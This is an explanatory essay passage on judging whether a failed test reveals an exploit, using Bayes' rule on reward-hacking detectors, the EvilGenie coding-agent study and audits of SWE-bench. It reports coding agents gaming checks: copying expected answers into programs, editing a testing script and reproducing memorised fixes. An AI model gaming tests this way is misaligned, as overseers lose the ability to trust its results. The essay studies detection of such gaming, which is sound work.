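Suppose a fragile strategy scores A when it works and zero when it fails, while a safe alternative always scores B. If the fragile strategy works in a share q of the sampled conditions, randomised training selects it only when qA > B. If A is 20 percent higher than B, training drops the fragile strategy when it fails in more than one in six sampled conditions, even if it would work perfectly in the real world.

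The value of q depends on the width of the training range. If a strategy still works when a parameter changes by up to m in either direction, and training varies that parameter uniformly by up to w in either direction, with w larger than m, then q = m/w. The strategy disappears once w is greater than m × A/B, so a strategy that is 20 percent better disappears once the range is more than 20 percent wider than its margin. Doyle's controller, which is stable only for a motor between about 0.93 and 1.01 times its modelled strength, would fail in about 60 percent of draws from a range of ±10 percent. No sensible training process would keep it, although it is the best controller for a motor of exactly the modelled strength.

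A strategy at a flat optimum loses little performance when its surroundings vary slightly, and one that can sense a difference and correct for it in time loses little even when they vary widely. Varying something that exists only in the simulator, such as Jakobi's random walls, in principle doesn't reduce a good strategy's performance at all.

Distinguishing simulator artefacts from real features helps explain why a strategy has vanished. If it disappears when training varies only details that have no real counterpart, it probably depended on them. If it survives that and disappears only when friction or motor strength varies, it may have been a legitimate strategy with little margin for error, and varying those properties over a narrower range or measuring them more accurately might bring it back.

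## How much a failure should count

Designers often have only one failed test and an odd-looking strategy to go on. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the failure should change their minds:

odds of an exploit after the failure = odds before it × P(fails | exploit) / P(fails | legitimate).

The odds that a strategy is an exploit are the probability that it is an exploit divided by the probability that it is legitimate, so a 10 percent probability of an exploit means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the share of exploits that fail the test, P(fails | exploit), divided by the share of legitimate strategies that fail it, P(fails | legitimate). If the ratio is 1, a failure does not change the odds.

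The starting odds that a strategy is an exploit reflect whatever the designers know before the test. They are higher for a gait that won a search through thousands of simulated candidates than for a braking point that a driver chose. The table uses a starting probability of 10 percent and an assumed failure rate of 90 percent for exploits.

| Legitimate strategies that fail | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an exploit after a failure |
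|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 6% | 15 | 63% |
| none | unlimited | 100% |

A failure multiplies the odds of an exploit by P(fails | exploit) / P(fails | legitimate), which cannot exceed 1 / P(fails | legitimate) even if every exploit fails. Doyle's controller fails in about 60 percent of draws when the motor's strength varies by up to 10 percent. For controllers like his, failing that test can raise the odds of an exploit by a factor of at most 1.7.

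Racing at the limit is the extreme case. Song and colleagues' fastest timetable and the networks Ferede and colleagues trained without randomisation all failed once the dynamics changed. If nearly every strategy tuned to one exact model fails this way, the ratio is close to 1, and the failure is almost no evidence of cheating.

The same failure would be more surprising in a network trained with 10 percent variation, since the networks trained that way did fairly well on the real drones. But that training would also have discouraged any exploit that relied on the varied parameters, so a failure would more likely come from something that nobody had varied, whether an artefact of the simulator or a real property of the drone.

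### The same detector where cheating is rare

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* reports a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent on simulated agents and games, where experts judged 21.3 percent of the episodes to be reward hacking. These three figures determine how often the detectors flag a clean episode:

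0.213 × 0.817 × (0.216 / 0.784) / 0.787 ≈ 0.061.

The detectors thus flag about 6 percent of clean episodes, so a flag is about 13 times as likely in a hacked episode as in a clean one (a likelihood ratio of 0.817 / 0.061). The next table applies the same error rates to two sets of 10,000 episodes, one in which hacks are as common as in the study and one in which only 2 percent of episodes are hacks.

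| | 21.3% hacks | 2% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 2,130 | 200 |
| Hacks flagged | 1,740 | 163 |
| Clean episodes | 7,870 | 9,800 |
| Clean episodes flagged | 479 | 597 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 21% |

The detectors are equally good in both columns, but in the second only about one flag in five is correct.

A rate of 2 percent is plausible. Three of the study's 15 environments were built to provoke hacking, which probably raised the overall rate. In three simulated applications, Shihab and colleagues found hacking in 11.6 to 18.7 percent of episodes, and in 2.9 to 4.2 percent after applying countermeasures. With the error rates above, only about a third of the flags would be correct at those lower levels, and that share would fall further if countermeasures made hacking rarer still.

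A stricter threshold helps somewhat. Shihab and colleagues estimate that requiring more confidence before flagging an episode would raise precision to between 85 and 90 percent and lower recall to between 65 and 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, if 2 percent of episodes are hacks, 30 to 40 percent of flags would be correct, and the detectors would miss about a third of the hacks.

The calculation rests on some assumptions:

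- The precision, recall and hacking rate describe the same mix of episodes. The researchers averaged precision and recall over several held-out groups, so the 6 percent is approximate.
- The error rates stay the same when hacks are rarer. They may not, because the hacks that survive countermeasures are probably subtler. Of 50 missed hacks that the researchers examined, 38 percent were subtle cases that had stayed below the detection threshold.
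- The experts' labels are right. The experts agreed well overall, but least about "objective misalignment", where they had to tell misaligned behaviour from behaviour that was merely poor.

The paper also mentions an "overall 18% false positive rate" without defining it. If the detectors flagged 18 percent of clean episodes, their precision would be about 55 percent, not the reported 78.4 percent.

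These figures also come from six detectors that never changed the physics, so they illustrate how a low rate of cheating affects any detector but don't give the ratio for an invariance test on a robot. Nobody seems to have measured that ratio. Doing so would require a set of strategies that people had already sorted into exploits and legitimate ones by other means.

An average false alarm rate can also mislead about a particular case. Novel but legitimate strategies caused 42 percent of the false alarms, noisy rewards caused 28 percent, and agents that were performing badly caused 18 percent. Novel strategies were presumably a small minority of all clean episodes, so the detectors probably flag them at a rate well above 6 percent. Designers are also most likely to be unsure about these strategies.

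### Programs that fail hidden tests

Programming provides better data, because people can read a program and find out why it failed. The programming equivalent of a perturbation is a hidden test, which runs the finished program on inputs the programmer never saw.

*EvilGenie* gave 154 hard contest problems to three 2025 coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, a testing script and most of the test cases. It could read and edit all of these, so it could copy the expected answers into its program. The researchers held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

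In 14 of the 462 runs, the program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one and was flagged for human review. The table combines the paper's results for the 145 clear problems with those for nine ambiguous ones, where the tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. For example, one has infinitely many correct answers, but its test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1).

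| What the reviewers found | Clear problems | Ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | 2 | 5 |
| Heuristic that doesn't solve the problem in general | 3 | 0 |
| Correct method, but too slow | 3 | 0 |
| Honest attempt that missed an edge case | 1 | 0 |

Four of the 14 flags were honest errors, all from the clear problems, where they made up nearly half of the nine flags. The three slow programs come closest to a legitimate strategy that fails under changed conditions. Their method was right, but the largest input happened to be among the hidden ones, and each test had a six-second limit.

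The paper's figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for the clear problems. Of about 262 honest programs that passed the visible tests, four (1.5 percent) failed a hidden one. Of the eight hacks and heuristics that passed, five (63 percent) did. (This leaves out a run in which Gemini edited the testing script but also wrote a correct program.) The ratio is about 40, which is very good, though it depends on only eight hacks and heuristics. The starting odds that a program was a hack or heuristic were 8 to 262, so a failure raised them to just 5 to 4.

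The other three heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. The size of a failure also gives some information. Each honest program failed only one hidden test, but such a small failure doesn't show that a program is honest, because agents often mix a general method with copied answers and so pass many of the hidden tests.

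GPT-5, one of the language models that judged the finished programs, wrongly flagged about 1 percent of programs and missed 16.7 percent of the hacks, so its detection rate was about 80 times its false-flag rate. The hidden tests added little to GPT-5's judgments, so the researchers dropped them for a wider comparison of models and relied on the GPT-5 judge and a check for edited test files.

Both hacks that GPT-5 missed involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge had not seen the test cases, so a program written to match the faulty answer may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

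### Tests that reject correct programs

In EvilGenie's clear problems, an honest program that passed the visible tests rarely failed a hidden one. On larger software projects, such failures often come from flaws in the hidden tests.

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each task has hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate task to remove unfair ones.

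OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of these tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks and checked for features that the description never mentioned in 18.8 percent.

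One task is to make a diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A correct solution that uses any other name fails as soon as the tests start. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

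The 59.4 percent covers only the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. But someone interpreting a failure needs the rate among failures. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks, so tasks with faulty tests make up a growing share of the failures. For a task like the one with `get_annotation`, correct and incorrect fixes fail almost equally often, so the ratio is close to 1.

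Passing a faulty test can be more suspicious than failing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter had been added around a certain version of the software. OpenAI then found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks, so this material was evidently in their training data.

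ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that *EvilGenie* discusses, uses the same effect on purpose. It alters the tests so that no honest program can pass, and counts every pass as a hack.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

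Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. The best models pass 80.3 percent of the benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, then broken tasks that such a model passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

OpenAI has a stake in the results, since its own models compete on both benchmarks. But its examples from SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so anyone can check them. Mistakes remained in that benchmark even after experienced engineers had screened it, so a team that writes its own perturbations for a robot in an afternoon should expect to make similar ones.

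### What makes a failure count for more

The share of legitimate strategies that fail limits how high the ratio can go, so the surest way to improve it is to use a perturbation that legitimate strategies are bound to survive. The renamed train puzzles meet this condition completely. For a simulated robot, reducing the time step comes much closer to meeting it than changing the friction does.

The text experiments in *Detecting Proxy Gaming* show the same effect by degrees. The researchers tightened or loosened the automatic checks on whether a rewritten answer had kept its meaning, and recorded how the detector's errors changed.

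| Check on the rewrites | Gaming caught | Honest answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 82.1% | 14.8% | 5.5 |
| Standard | 78.6% | 6.2% | 13 |
| Strict | 71.3% | 3.1% | 23 |

The strict check misses more gaming, but a flag from it is about four times as strong as evidence of gaming than a flag from the loose check. The 14.8 percent figure is inconsistent with the precision the paper reports for the loose check, which implies about 8 percent. Calculating from the precision in all three rows gives ratios of about 10, 14 and 20, so the ratio rises either way.

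A separate measure of the true outcome also helps. The researchers removed their six detectors for simulated agents one at a time. Removing either of the two that compare the reward with true performance lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector left it at 0.787 or higher.

Such a measure is not always available, and someone has to define it. In that study, five experts proposed definitions of the true objective and voted on them over three rounds. The researchers say that a team with a good measure can compare the two scores to find out whether gaming is happening, but needs a perturbation to find out how.

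The most direct evidence is how the strategy got its result. The GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie* did well because it read the programs. The same paper reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent with an AI judge on more complex tasks, and the same share of missed hacks. That lowers the ratio from about 80 to 18. Contest programs are short and have clear goals, so they are probably easier to judge than most work.

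Inspection also finds exploits that no hidden test could. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change history. A copied solution is correct, so it passes hidden tests. For a physical strategy, the equivalent of reading the program is watching the motion and checking which forces produce it, which is how people recognised the sliding robot.

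Two pieces of evidence multiply the odds separately only if their errors are independent. A network trained for stronger motors than the drone has will miss gates on every flight, so three failed flights with the same drone are hardly more informative than one. A failed flight plus a video of the simulated drone passing through the edge of a gate would be much stronger evidence that the network exploits the simulator, because a legitimate strategy with mismatched motors would not produce the video.

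Passing a test also has a likelihood ratio, which is often close to 1. The stress test caught only 12 to 18 percent of the text exploits that didn't depend on layout. If it also flags 6 percent of honest answers, passing it multiplies the odds of such an exploit by only about 0.9. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming*, a detector that compares the judge's scores with human ones caught 67 to 71 percent of the same exploits.
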